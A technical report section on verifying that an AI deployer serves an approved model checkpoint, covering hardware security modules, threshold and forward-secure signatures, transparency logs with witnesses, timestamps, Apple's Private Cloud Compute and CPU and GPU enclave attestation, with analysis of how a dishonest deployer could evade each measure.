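Keeping the signing key in a file is the weakest choice, even for an honest deployer, because nobody can establish how many copies exist or who has them, and anyone with a copy can make valid signatures indefinitely (CalyxOS, 2026). CalyxOS, a project that makes a privacy-focused version of Android, faced this problem when one of its founders left in 2025. It had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its keys, but it stopped releasing updates while it replaced them and reworked its procedures. LWN's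 *Some turbulence at CalyxOS* (2025) reported an expected pause of four to six months, but full releases resumed only in July 2026, according to updates to the project's open letter (CalyxOS, 2025).

A deployer can't prove to an auditor that it has deleted a key file. It can show an empty disk, but it may have a copy on another one.

### What a hardware security module prevents

Software on the host usually sends data to a hardware security module (HSM) through a standard interface called PKCS#11. Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025) explains that to sign a checkpoint this way, the user gives the reference tool the key's address on the device instead of a key file. The tool can read the device's PIN from an ordinary file on the host, which is convenient for automated releases. Any program that can read that file and reach the device can then request signatures.

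An HSM also has an access policy that determines what each credential holder can do. CalyxOS set up separate credentials for an operator who does the daily signing, an administrator and an auditor, so that the operator can't change the device's settings. CalyxOS acknowledges that the operator can't extract the keys but could still "sign arbitrary things" with them, such as a malicious app.

A stricter policy inside the HSM would not easily solve this. For the elliptic-curve keys that Sigstore's tool uses, the HSM typically receives only a hash of the statement to be signed, and the hashes for A and B both look like random bits. The HSM has neither the weights nor a record of which checkpoint anyone approved, so it can check the credential but not whether the checkpoint should be signed.

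The HSM's log is a partial remedy. CalyxOS turned on a mode in which the device stops working when its log is full, so the operator has to save the entries before signing more. The project's software copies them to an append-only repository, which checks that each entry links to the one before. An auditor could then compare the number of signatures with the number of published releases and ask about any extra signatures. However, the device does not sign its log, so a deployer that controls the host could send the auditor an invented one. The entries also hold so little information that investigators would need every signed file as well. Even if the log were reliable, the deployer could describe the signature on $M_B$ as a test.

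HSMs are still worth using against outsiders. If someone breaks into a build server that holds a key file, the owner has to replace the key. If the key is in an HSM, the owner can cut off the intruder's access and keep using the key, although any signatures the intruder has already obtained will still verify.

### Certification and physical attack

Buyers judge HSMs largely by FIPS 140-3, a US government standard with four levels of security. atsec (2019), a company that tests security products, summarises the physical requirements:

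- Level 1 requires only production-grade components.
- Level 2 adds an opaque covering and evidence of tampering, such as a seal that breaks.
- Level 3 requires the device to detect and respond when someone opens its covers or doors, typically by erasing its keys. It also requires a strong enclosure or coating and protection against direct probing.
- Level 4 surrounds the device with an envelope that detects tampering. The device must also withstand abnormal conditions, such as extreme voltage or temperature, and deliberately induced faults.

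Many devices still have certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled those certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026, but it allows the devices to be bought for existing systems after that. An auditor may therefore find a deployer's device certified under either version.

These levels measure how hard it is to extract a key. They don't cover whether an authorised user should have requested a particular signature, so that user can get $M_B$ signed as easily on a Level 4 device as on a Level 1 device.

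Certified devices can also have flaws. CERT-EU told European institutions in *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) that researchers had broken into one. In 2025 testers reached the outer computer of an Entrust HSM appliance through a USB port on its front panel. Entrust stresses in *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) that the testers did not reach the module inside or its keys, and that the attack needed physical access and time. The company has since issued a fix. NIST's related record, *CVE-2025-59702*, describes a flaw that let someone with physical access and elevated privileges falsify tamper events.

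Entrust also points out that its HSMs are meant for physically secure sites, as the certification standards require. This condition is sensible for most customers, but it doesn't protect against a suspect deployer who controls the site's security. Key extraction matters most when an outsider governs the device's policy or reads its log, because a copy of the key would let the deployer sign outside that policy and without being logged.

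### Proof that a key was made inside the device

Many HSMs can produce a key attestation, which is a signed statement about a key. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each device at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the owner creates a signing key, the device uses its factory key to sign a description of the new key. A verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and checks that the described key is the one that signed the checkpoint.

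Google Cloud's *Verifying attestations* explains how to tell from a key's attestation whether the key can leave the device and whether the device generated it or someone imported it. Import matters because the importer may have kept the original. Thales' *Verifying HSM Authenticity or Key Attestation* describes a confirmation that an RSA key has always been inside one of the company's HSMs. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Managed HSM keys with key attestation* gives customers a script that checks certificates from Microsoft and from Marvell, which makes the hardware.

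A small project can do this too. FMD, an open-source Android app, publishes such a statement for the signing keys it made in an inexpensive Nitrokey device. Users compare the fingerprint in the statement with that of the key that signed the app. As FMD's *Attestation* explains, they can then trust the hardware vendor on this point rather than the app's maintainers.

This helps a verifier who suspects the deployer, because the manufacturer now supports the deployer's claim that no copy of the key exists. But the statement describes only the key's origin and properties, and the deployer could truthfully publish one for the key that signed B.

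CalyxOS chose a YubiHSM 2, which is too small to hold all of CalyxOS's signing keys, so the project stores them outside the device in encrypted form and loads them when needed. A "wrap key" inside the HSM decrypts them. Anyone who obtains the wrap key and the encrypted files can copy every signing key, however well the HSM protects them in use.

CalyxOS backed up its wrap key by splitting it into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. The official set-up program briefly keeps the whole wrap key in memory, so the project conducted the set-up as a ceremony. It bought a computer from a randomly selected shop, kept it offline, and had the operator read the hash of the ceremony software aloud so everyone present could check it. Trail of Bits' *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026), an outside review of the software, rated one problem as medium: the checks after a factory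 reset could not rule out rogue administrator keys. In a ceremony run by a suspect deployer, an outsider would have to check for such keys and see who takes the shares home.

### Cloud services and outside signers

A deployer that rents an HSM from a cloud company does not control the hardware. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed its key service so that even its own employees cannot retrieve a customer's key in readable form. According to an older AWS description, changing the HSMs' firmware requires several people, under review by an independent group within the company. When a customer wants the same key in several regions, the service copies it, but only between its own HSMs.

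The customer keeps the power to sign. Its programs can submit data to the service and receive signatures, and the customer decides which of its accounts may do so. A deployer can therefore have $M_B$ signed without physical access to the signing device.

Sometimes the deployer is the cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all serve AI models and sell key storage. If Google signed a checkpoint with a key in its own service, only the manufacturer's certificate in the key statement would come from outside Google.

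If an outside party holds the key, such as the body that approved A, the deployer can neither copy the key nor order a signature, and has to deceive or corrupt the holder. How hard that is depends on what the holder checks. A holder that signs any manifest the deployer submits adds little beyond delay. The holder should sign only a manifest that it computed from the weights it evaluated, on a machine the deployer does not control.

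Under this arrangement, the outside party can delay releases, because each quantized copy or changed template needs another approval. Someone outside the deployer also has to handle secret weights. The key holder becomes a target too, because a single corrupt employee there may be enough to get B signed. Dividing the key among several holders addresses this last risk.

### Signing with k of n shares

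In a threshold signature scheme, $n$ parties each hold a share of the key, and any $k$ of them can make a signature together. The usual way to create the shares is Shamir's secret sharing, from 1979, which CalyxOS used for its backup. Let $d$ be the signing key. Choose a random polynomial $f$ of degree $k-1$ with $f(0) = d$, and give holder $i$ the value $f(i)$. Any $k$ points determine the polynomial, so any set $S$ of $k$ holders can find $d$ from a weighted sum of their shares:

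$$d = \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i f(i), \qquad \lambda_i = \prod_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} \frac{j}{j - i}$$

All arithmetic is modulo a large prime. With fewer than $k$ shares, every value of $d$ remains equally possible.

If the holders used this formula directly, the whole key would appear on one machine, and whoever ran that machine could keep it. Threshold signing avoids this. A Schnorr signature, for example, contains the number $s = r + c\,d$, where $r$ is random and secret and $c$ is a hash that depends on the message. Each holder picks its own random $r_i$ and computes

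$$s_i = r_i + c\,\lambda_i f(i)$$

The sum of these parts is a valid $s$ for $r = \sum r_i$, although nobody has seen $d$ or anyone else's share. Practical protocols such as FROST add protection against holders who choose their random numbers dishonestly. The hardware keys in Sigstore's tool use ECDSA. Threshold versions of ECDSA exist, but they are more complicated because ECDSA multiplies secret values together.

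CalyxOS's three-of-five share rule protects the backup against copying, but a single operator can still use the HSM to sign. Threshold signing would require three of the five shares for every signature.

If the deployer generated the key and then handed out shares, it may have kept the whole key. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place. Alternatively, each holder can have a separate key, and the verifier can require valid signatures from at least three of five named parties. Separate signatures take more space, but they show who signed. An ordinary threshold signature looks the same as a signature from one person, so a verifier can't tell from it whether three parties took part.

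### What independence is worth

Take a scheme with three of five holders, and suppose the deployer, acting from outside, has a 5% chance of corrupting each one. If these events are independent, the probability that it corrupts at least three is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (0.05)^i (0.95)^{5-i} \approx 0.00116$$

or about 0.12%. With a single holder it would be 5%, so the scheme makes the forgery about 43 times less likely.

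The calculation changes quickly once the deployer has shares of its own:

| Shares the deployer controls | Others it must corrupt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 14% |
| 3 or more | None | 100% |

If the deployer holds two of the five shares, B has a 14% chance of getting a signature, even though the deployer cannot sign alone. That chance is higher than with one outside holder and no threshold.

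The same happens, less visibly, when all five holders answer to the same management. Let $q$ be the probability that managers order everyone to sign and everyone obeys. If the holders are otherwise independent, the chance of a bad signature becomes

$$q + (1 - q) \times 0.00116$$

For $q = 5\%$ this is about 5.1%, almost entirely because of the order from above. In the running example the managers want B signed, so $q$ is close to 1 unless staff refuse. Raising the requirement to five of five would hardly change this.

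Holders can also all sign the wrong hash even if none of them is corrupt. If they all rely on the same release document to confirm that the hash they are asked to sign belongs to A, they will all be wrong if that document is false. Each holder needs an independent way to get A's hash.

### Approval by several people

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise any new model before it goes into production. They also recommend independent verification that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and logs of who approved the model and what testing it went through. They worry about executives and also about junior researchers, who work directly with the weights and attract less attention.

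Such a rule works well against one rogue engineer, who would have to persuade colleagues with no reason to help, but less well against a chief executive, who can choose the approvers, replace one who objects or change the rule. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as evidence of what concentrated power can do without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to A and B because its cars detected official tests and polluted less during them than on the road.

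Requiring several employees to approve a signature still gives some protection against their own management, because each one is a potential witness. If three people must approve B and each has an independent 10% chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. The 10% is illustrative, and fear of dismissal or a plausible cover story would lower it. The protection depends largely on whether approvers can report safely and understand what they are approving.

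For a verifier, the number of people who must approve a signature matters less than how many of them the deployer can't dismiss. A regulator, an outside auditor and the original developer could each hold a share of the key, so that the deployer holds too few to sign alone. The deployer will reasonably object that outsiders could then block an urgent fix. Under a three-of-five rule, signing can continue if two holders are ill or have lost their devices, but three holders who refuse can stop every release.

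Signing can also be divided by time. CoSAI recommends one signature when training ends and another at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. If a separate team signs when training ends, anyone who later substitutes B also needs that team's signature or has to explain why the hashes differ. If both teams report to the person who wants B, this again depends on someone being willing to refuse.

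### Erasing old keys

With an ordinary signature scheme, someone who steals the key can sign a manifest and claim that the signature is two years old. Forward-secure signatures, which Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner formally defined in 1999, limit the damage from such a theft. The public key stays the same, but the secret key changes each period, for example every month. Each signature includes its period number, which the verifier also checks.

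Bellare and Miner's construction updates the key by squaring. Each secret number $s_t$ for period $t$ gives the next one by

$$s_{t+1} = s_t^2 \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the product of two large secret primes. The signer computes $s_{t+1}$ and erases $s_t$. Going forward is easy, but going back means finding a square root modulo $N$, which is as hard as factoring $N$. A thief who takes the key in month 9 can therefore sign for month 9 and every later month, but can't forge a signature for month 3.

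Forward security protects an honest signer's past signatures if the key is later stolen, so the owner can withdraw the key without casting doubt on older releases. It does not prevent forgeries for later periods. Preventing those requires the owner to retire the key and verifiers to stop accepting it, which did not happen in time with the 2016 key that Storm-0558 used.

The guarantee also assumes that the signer erases each old key. A deployer that keeps $s_0$ can compute the key for any month by repeated squaring. If it generated $N$ and kept the two primes, it can also compute earlier keys from the current one. In either case, it can sign $M_B$ today with the key for month 3, and no mathematical test can distinguish that signature from one made in month 3.

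This would be harder if an HSM generated the key and erased each old version internally, and nobody could restore an earlier state from a backup. But Google Cloud's instructions for checking key properties cover how a key entered the device and whether it can leave, not whether it was erased. A verifier who wants to know when the deployer signed needs someone other than the deployer to have recorded the signature at the time.

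## Public logs and timestamps

A deployer that holds its own signing key chooses who sees each signature and what date it carries. A public log removes both choices if verifiers accept only logged signatures. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without detection, so a deployer that wants others to accept its signature on $M_B$ has to reveal that the signature exists.

A folder of signed approvals on the deployer's own server doesn't have this effect. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft written for the IETF, points out that every record in such a collection may still verify after someone has deleted, reordered or invented others. As a general remedy, Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed requiring whoever runs the log to be able to prove to outside auditors that a recorded event is still there and that the log agrees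 with what the auditors saw earlier.

The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, note that a log lets the people affected by a false certificate find out about it, but can't prevent an authority from issuing one. Similarly, a log of model signatures doesn't prevent the deployer from signing B.

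### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A log may hold millions of entries, and most verifiers don't want to download them all. The operator therefore arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that Gan and Ghodsi used to hash weights on a GPU. In the version that Laurie and colleagues define, the operator hashes each entry $d$ and then combines the hashes in pairs:

$$L(d) = H(0 \,\|\, d), \qquad N(x, y) = H(1 \,\|\, x \,\|\, y)$$

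The sign $\|$ joins strings of bytes. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a combined pair as an entry. Writing $L_i$ for the hash of entry $i$, a log with four entries has the root

$$R_4 = N\big(N(L_1, L_2),\, N(L_3, L_4)\big)$$

The operator signs the root, the number of entries, and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, commits the operator to the whole list.

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. Suppose the signature on $M_A$ is entry 3. The operator sends the verifier two hashes, $L_4$ and $N(L_1, L_2)$. The verifier computes $L_3$ itself, combines it with $L_4$, combines the result with $N(L_1, L_2)$, and checks that this gives $R_4$. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with $2^{20}$ entries, about a million, needs 20 hashes, and a log with a billion needs 30. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof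 for a million entries is 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. If the verifier has kept $R_4$ and the log now has eight entries, the operator sends the root of entries 5 to 8, and the verifier checks that

$$R_8 = N(R_4, R_{5\text{–}8})$$

An operator that had changed any of the first four entries could pass this check only by finding a collision in the hash function. The proof needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes for a log of $n$ entries, so a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes (672 bytes).

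### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore's keyless method combines a log with keys that signers use only once. The project recommends it as the default for signing models. Sigstore's *Threat Model* and its *Security model* describe the process:

1. The signer's software creates a new key pair in memory and never saves the signing key to disk.
2. The signer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming the account. An automated release process can use a machine identity instead.
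3. The software sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that ties the key to the account for a short time, and publishes the certificate in a log.
4. The software signs the checkpoint's manifest.
5. It sends the signature, the certificate and the hash of what it signed to a second log, Rekor, which returns evidence of the entry.
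6. The verifier checks that the certificate names the expected account, that the signature is valid, that both logs have the right entries, and that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

There is no long-lived key to steal or to lock in an HSM, but the verifier now has to trust several other parties:

| Trusted party | What it could do if dishonest | How others could find out |
|---|---|---|
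| Whoever controls the login account | Sign anything in that account's name | The signatures appear in Rekor |
| The identity provider | Sign as any of its users | The certificates and signatures appear in the logs |
| Fulcio | Issue a certificate in anyone's name | The certificates appear in Fulcio's log |
| The operators of the two logs | Deny that an entry exists, alter times, or show different entries to different people | Monitors compare what they have seen |
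| The holders of Sigstore's root keys | Replace any of Sigstore's services | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore could not recover without the root keys |

Five people from different companies and universities hold the root keys. The other parties may be less independent of the deployer. A company controls its employees' work accounts, so it can use one to sign B as easily as it could use its own key. If the deployer is Google, it also runs the identity provider.

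According to Sigstore, logging prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name unnoticed. It is of limited help to outsiders who suspect the company itself because, as Sigstore acknowledges, a signature shows that someone logged in to a particular account, but not that they should have signed.

A deployer could run all of Sigstore's services privately. Two of the users interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) had customised components or local installations. A private installation can be sensible for internal software, but the deployer would then run its own log. The verifier therefore has to specify which installation it trusts as well as which account.

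### One log, two versions

Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different people inconsistent versions of the log. For example, an operator helping the deployer could prepare two lists that are identical up to entry 999. Entry 1,000 is the signature on $M_A$ in the auditors' version and the signature on $M_B$ in the customers' version. The operator signs both tree heads. As long as each audience sees only its own version, every inclusion and consistency proof will verify.

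The two tree heads prove fraud, because the same operator signed both and they have the same number of entries but different roots. However, someone has to compare them to discover this. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) formally analyzes schemes in which users pass tree heads on to monitors. It finds that this lets monitors detect a log with two versions but doesn't stop the operator from creating them. Customers may have relied on B for some time before anyone compares the tree heads.

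Witnesses can prevent the fraud instead of detecting it later. A witness is an outside party that signs a log's tree head only after checking a consistency proof from the last tree head it signed. Users reject any tree head without enough witness signatures. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) proposed a design in which witnesses do not need to communicate with one another. Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that witnesses have little work to do, because each stores only the latest tree head for each log and the log supplies the proof.

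How many witnesses must sign depends on how many might be dishonest. If there are $n$ witnesses and each tree head needs $k$ signatures, any two groups of $k$ have at least $2k - n$ members in common. An honest witness never signs two conflicting tree heads, so a log can't maintain two versions if

$$2k - n > f$$

where $f$ is the number of dishonest witnesses. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) envisaged very large groups, in which more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand about 1,000 that colluded.

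In a small group of witnesses, one dishonest member can be enough to split a log. Valsorda's demonstration is a directory of encryption keys whose log needs signatures from two of three witnesses. The witnesses are run by a team at Google, the VPN company Mullvad, and Valsorda's own organisation, Geomys, which also runs the log. One dishonest witness is enough here because $2k - n = 1$, although Valsorda writes that a split would require a quorum of witnesses to collude with the log. Geomys could show one version to Google and another to Mullvad, and sign both itself. A deployer that ran a log and one of its three witnesses could do the same with A and B. Requiring three signatures out of four would prevent this if the other three witnesses were honest.

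Monitors can also require more witness signatures than ordinary users do. Valsorda warns that if users need signatures from only 3 of 10 witnesses, monitors have to see signatures from at least 8. Any group of 3 then includes at least one witness from the monitors' group, although that witness still has to be honest.

Witnesses are only starting to become available. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 dedicated devices with custodians around the world, but a single Google team is responsible for the network. In 2026, Transparency.dev listed that team's cloud witnesses for development and staging, while the production version was still in preparation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a similar situation at another operator.

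Sigstore has redesigned its log as Rekor v2 and, according to its release notes, enabled witnessing there in November 2025. It had planned to make v2 the default but has since decided to keep the older version as the default for the foreseeable future, so signers who want v2 have to choose it.

### Timestamps and backdating

The signer gets a trusted timestamp by sending the hash of a signature to an outside authority, which signs the hash together with the current time. This proves that the signature existed by that time, without revealing the model.

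Such a timestamp prevents backdating, which a signature scheme alone can't do. If the deployer has kept its key for month 3 and uses it in month 9 to sign $M_B$, an honest authority will date the signature to month 9. With keyless signing, if the deployer secretly saves a one-time key and uses it after the certificate expires, the timestamp falls outside the certificate's validity period and verification fails.

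The timestamp authority must be independent of the deployer. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that signers can choose a public or a private authority, and a deployer that runs its own authority can write any date. A verifier should accept timestamps only from authorities on its own list.

Even with accurate timestamps, the deployer could choose later which checkpoint to claim it had approved. In month 3 it could obtain timestamps for ten checkpoints and keep them all private. Six months later it could present whichever one suited it as the version it had approved in month 3. A public log makes this harder, because all ten signatures would have been public since month 3 and someone could ask what the other nine were for.

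Logs also limit how far an operator can backdate an entry. To make a new entry look six months old, the operator would have to insert it among the old ones, and the log would no longer be consistent with the tree heads that monitors and witnesses had saved since then. But Sigstore acknowledges that the operator of the original Rekor, which issues its own timestamps, could forge them much more easily within a short window. Rekor v2 leaves timestamps to a separate service, so a false date would usually need that service's cooperation. Signing to v2 without a timestamp leaves no trusted time, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, which documents a software project called AICR, says its tool does not allow this.

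### Who reads the log

A log exposes the signature on $M_B$ only if someone checks the log. Sigstore advises signers to watch the logs for unexpected uses of their own identities. This works against a thief, but a deployer that signs B deliberately won't report itself, so an auditor, a regulator or the developer of A has to watch the deployer's accounts. They also need a fixed list of the accounts whose signatures count, or the deployer can sign B from an account that nobody is watching.

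Few people seem to monitor these logs. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, eight of the interviewed Sigstore users used Rekor, but the interviewees hardly mentioned monitoring or witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* offers a partial explanation, which is that people who have done some of the checks easily believe they have verified the log. Proofs and witnesses show that the log's operator is behaving correctly, but someone still has to examine the entries for signs of wrongdoing.

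Monitoring can also be impractical. NVIDIA wanted to find any signature made in AICR's name that did not belong to one of its releases. The original Rekor can't search for the kind of automated identity AICR uses, so a monitor would have to read every entry from every Sigstore user. NVIDIA found that its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew, so an hour of new entries took roughly two days to read. Rekor v2 serves entries in batches of 256, and NVIDIA says a single program can keep up with it. A monitor watching a deployer that uses the older log may face the same backlog.

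The verifier's software must also require a log entry that matches the signature. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703* describes a flaw in older versions of Cosign, Sigstore's general signing tool, that let a specially made bundle pass verification with an unrelated log entry. If the verifier also accepts signatures made with an ordinary key and no log entry, the deployer can bypass the log.

### What the deployer can still do

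If these conditions hold, the deployer can't give customers a signed B while auditors know only about A, because any signature the customers accept is in the same log that the auditors read. The deployer also can't backdate an approval for B after an incident.

The deployer can still log B openly under a harmless name. Rekor records a hash rather than the weights, and witnesses don't examine what the entries refer to. If a monitor asks about the unfamiliar hash, the deployer can claim it is a test build or a quantized copy of A. When each release has dozens of honest variants, one more will attract little attention. The monitor can ask for the files, but using the log doesn't oblige the deployer to provide them. It would help for verifiers to accept a checkpoint only if the log also contains a signature on the same manifest from the body that approved A. The deployer would then have to deceive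 that body as well.

The deployer could also present a version that is no longer approved. Valsorda notes that an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest. If the approving body finds a backdoor in an early version of A and approves a corrected one, the proof for the early version remains valid. The verifier therefore needs a separate, current list of withdrawn versions.

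The simplest way for a deployer to evade a public log is to log A and run B. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers AI records on blockchains, considers an entry stating that model X received input Y and returned Z. The entry doesn't prove that anyone ran X, even if it includes a hash of X's weights. A deployer who logs A and runs B never needs a signature on $M_B$, so even a perfect log contains nothing suspicious.

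### Apple's published server software

A service can connect a public log to the software its servers are running by publishing measurements of that software and having users' devices check them. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In 2024 Apple promised that devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). The server provides this proof through an attestation, a report signed by its hardware, and each device compares the measurement in the report with a public append-only log.

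According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can use their own Macs to check that the log is consistent, download the software for each release, run it in a virtual machine with demonstration models, and modify and debug it. Apple's original terms, reposted on ComputerBase, allow up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing its software. During that time, outsiders may know that a new version exists but be unable to examine it.

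In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that Apple releases only part of the source code, and that researchers can't rebuild the published programs from it to confirm that they match. In one test, the team replaced the signature on an access token with zeros. The server accepted the token, even though the published source code includes a check of that signature. The flaw did not open the service to everyone, because a valid token of another kind was still needed. But it shows that reading the published source was not enough to predict how the servers behaved.

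Apple doesn't give outsiders open access to the production model. Dittmar and colleagues compared its answers over several months and concluded that the model had not changed, although Apple announced a new one during that time. To rule out a substituted model, a service would need to log the hash of its weights and include the weights in what the hardware measures.

Apple also decides which software enters the log. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that some of the service would run on Google's servers, and committed to publishing all the programs and an append-only ledger of the hardware. Apple's devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. If Apple approved a harmful release, the release's log entry would be as valid as any other.

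Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, wrote two photo-processing programs for a small system with simulated hardware and put the measurements of both in a signed log. One program also kept about 48 kilobytes of training data derived from each photograph, from which they could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. On 27 test photographs, both programs passed every check and returned identical images. Users could tell from the measurements that the programs were different, but someone had to examine the programs to find out which one kept the data. Husain and Nguyen don't suggest that Apple keeps such data.

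## Enclaves and remote attestation

Apple's devices use a server only if its hardware signs an acceptable report, and a verifier could use the same method to check whether a deployer is running A or B. The method has to work even if the computer's owner wants it to fail. Most of the checks described so far run as ordinary programs on the host, where the deployer can replace them. An enclave should be protected from the deployer, even on the deployer's own machine.

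AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the design treats the host's software as an adversary. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never holds, and it detects attempts to swap pages of that memory or replay old ones. A deployer with full administrator rights can still pause the enclave or shut it down, but can't read A's weights there or secretly replace them with B's. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

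### How the chip produces a report

AMD burns secret values into each chip at the factory. A small security processor on the chip derives the attestation key from those values and its firmware version, so the key is different on each chip and changes with the firmware version. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key. That certificate chains through an intermediate key to a root key that AMD keeps in HSMs.

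When the host starts an enclave, the security processor hashes the enclave's initial contents one page of memory at a time. In simplified form, it computes

$$D_i = \mathrm{SHA384}\big(D_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA384}(p_i) \,\|\, a_i \,\|\, t_i\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the content of page $i$, $a_i$ is its address, and $t_i$ is its type and permissions. The last value, $D_n$, is the measurement. Changing one byte, loading a page at another address or loading the pages in another order gives a different result. In a typical set-up, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, a small initial file system, and the state in which the processor starts.

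The enclave then generates its own key pair, with secret key $sk_E$ and public key $pk_E$. The secret key stays in the encrypted memory. The verifier sends a fresh random number $r$, known as a nonce, and the enclave asks the security processor for a report. It may add 64 bytes of its own choice, which is enough for a hash of $pk_E$ and $r$. The attestation report is roughly

$$\rho = \mathrm{Sign}_{AK}\big(D_n,\ \text{settings},\ \text{firmware version},\ H(pk_E \,\|\, r)\big)$$

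with $AK$ standing for the attestation key. The nonce shows that the report is new. The hash of $pk_E$ prevents a more interesting trick, in which the deployer gets a genuine report from an enclave that runs A and presents it on a connection that ends at B. The user encrypts to $pk_E$, and only the enclave can decrypt the message.

The verifier has several things to check:

1. The certificates lead to AMD's root key, and AMD has not revoked any of them. The verifier should already have its own copy of the root's public key, because someone who controls the network could supply a false one.
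2. The signature on the report is valid.
3. The measurement equals the expected one.
4. Debugging is off, and the firmware is not an old version with known flaws.
5. The 64 bytes match the enclave's public key and the nonce.

A valid signature alone shows only that the report came from an AMD chip. The deployer can get a signed report for any program, including one that serves B, so the third check matters most. Asad and colleagues describe a tool that computes the expected measurement from the firmware, the kernel and the other parts. The verifier needs the same bytes as the deployer, because even a timestamp left by a compiler will change the result. If the verifier gets the expected value from the deployer instead, it learns nothing from the comparison.

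AMD also lets the owner of the enclave's software sign the expected measurement in advance, and the chip will not start the enclave if the actual measurement differs. A verifier can then accept any software that a particular key has authorised, without tracking every release. But if the deployer holds that key, it can authorise software that loads B, and the verifier is again relying on a signature from the party it suspects.

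### Adding the weights

The measurement doesn't cover anything the enclave loads after it starts, such as files from a disk. A large model's weights are normally loaded at that stage, so two enclaves with identical software have the same measurement even if they load different weights.

The program in an enclave is often a generic loader, so a verifier who checks only its measurement can't tell which model it loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends this design, in which the loader contains nothing specific to any particular model. Everyone can then inspect the loader without seeing the developer's secrets, and it rarely has to change.

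One remedy is for the loader to hash the weights and include the result, $h_W$, in the 64 bytes:

$$H(pk_E \,\|\, h_W \,\|\, r)$$

The verifier compares $h_W$ with the hash of A that it received from the approving body. It can trust that the loader computed $h_W$ correctly because the measurement covers the loader's code. This largely meets the second condition from the start of the report, that something the verifier trusts must hash the bytes the model uses.

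The loader should copy the weights into protected memory and then hash that copy. Otherwise the deployer, which controls the disk, could supply weights A when the loader computes the hash and different weights B when the loader reads the disk again to run the model. Asad and colleagues give the same advice about messages from the host, which can change while the enclave is reading them.

The other remedy is to put the weights on a disk image whose root hash is part of the measurement. Linux's dm-verity feature arranges a disk's blocks in a Merkle tree and checks each block against the root as it reads it. If the root hash is on the kernel's command line, it enters the measurement at launch. A deployer that replaces A with B must then also change the root hash, or the reads will fail, and changing the hash changes the measurement.

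Putting the weights in the disk image gives the verifier a single value to compare, but each new checkpoint needs a new expected measurement. Hashing the weights at load keeps the software's measurement stable and reports the weight hash separately, which is more convenient for a deployer that changes models often. Either method can also cover the chat template and the configuration, since the disk image can contain the files in the manifest $M_A$ or the loader can hash them.

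### Why the GPU needs its own report

The processor's enclave protects only the processor and its memory, while large models run on GPUs. The weights have to cross the link between the two chips, and the GPU needs them unencrypted to compute with them. If the GPU were unprotected, the deployer could let the enclave load and hash A, then overwrite the copy in GPU memory with B.

Protecting only the GPU would not work either. NVIDIA introduced a protected mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that this mode depends on a CPU enclave, which holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. A deployer that controlled the CPU side could send B to a genuine GPU.

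As the GPU starts, it agrees on a shared secret with the driver in the enclave. Both derive session keys from this secret and use the keys to protect commands and data on the link. The GPU also has an identity key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip, and an attestation key derived from the chip's built-in identity.

According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report with a chain of certificates. The report identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware the GPU starts with. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those versions and compares the measurements one by one. If they all match, it treats the GPU as being in an expected state. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the individual results, such as whether the report's signature is valid and whether a certificate has expired or been revoked.

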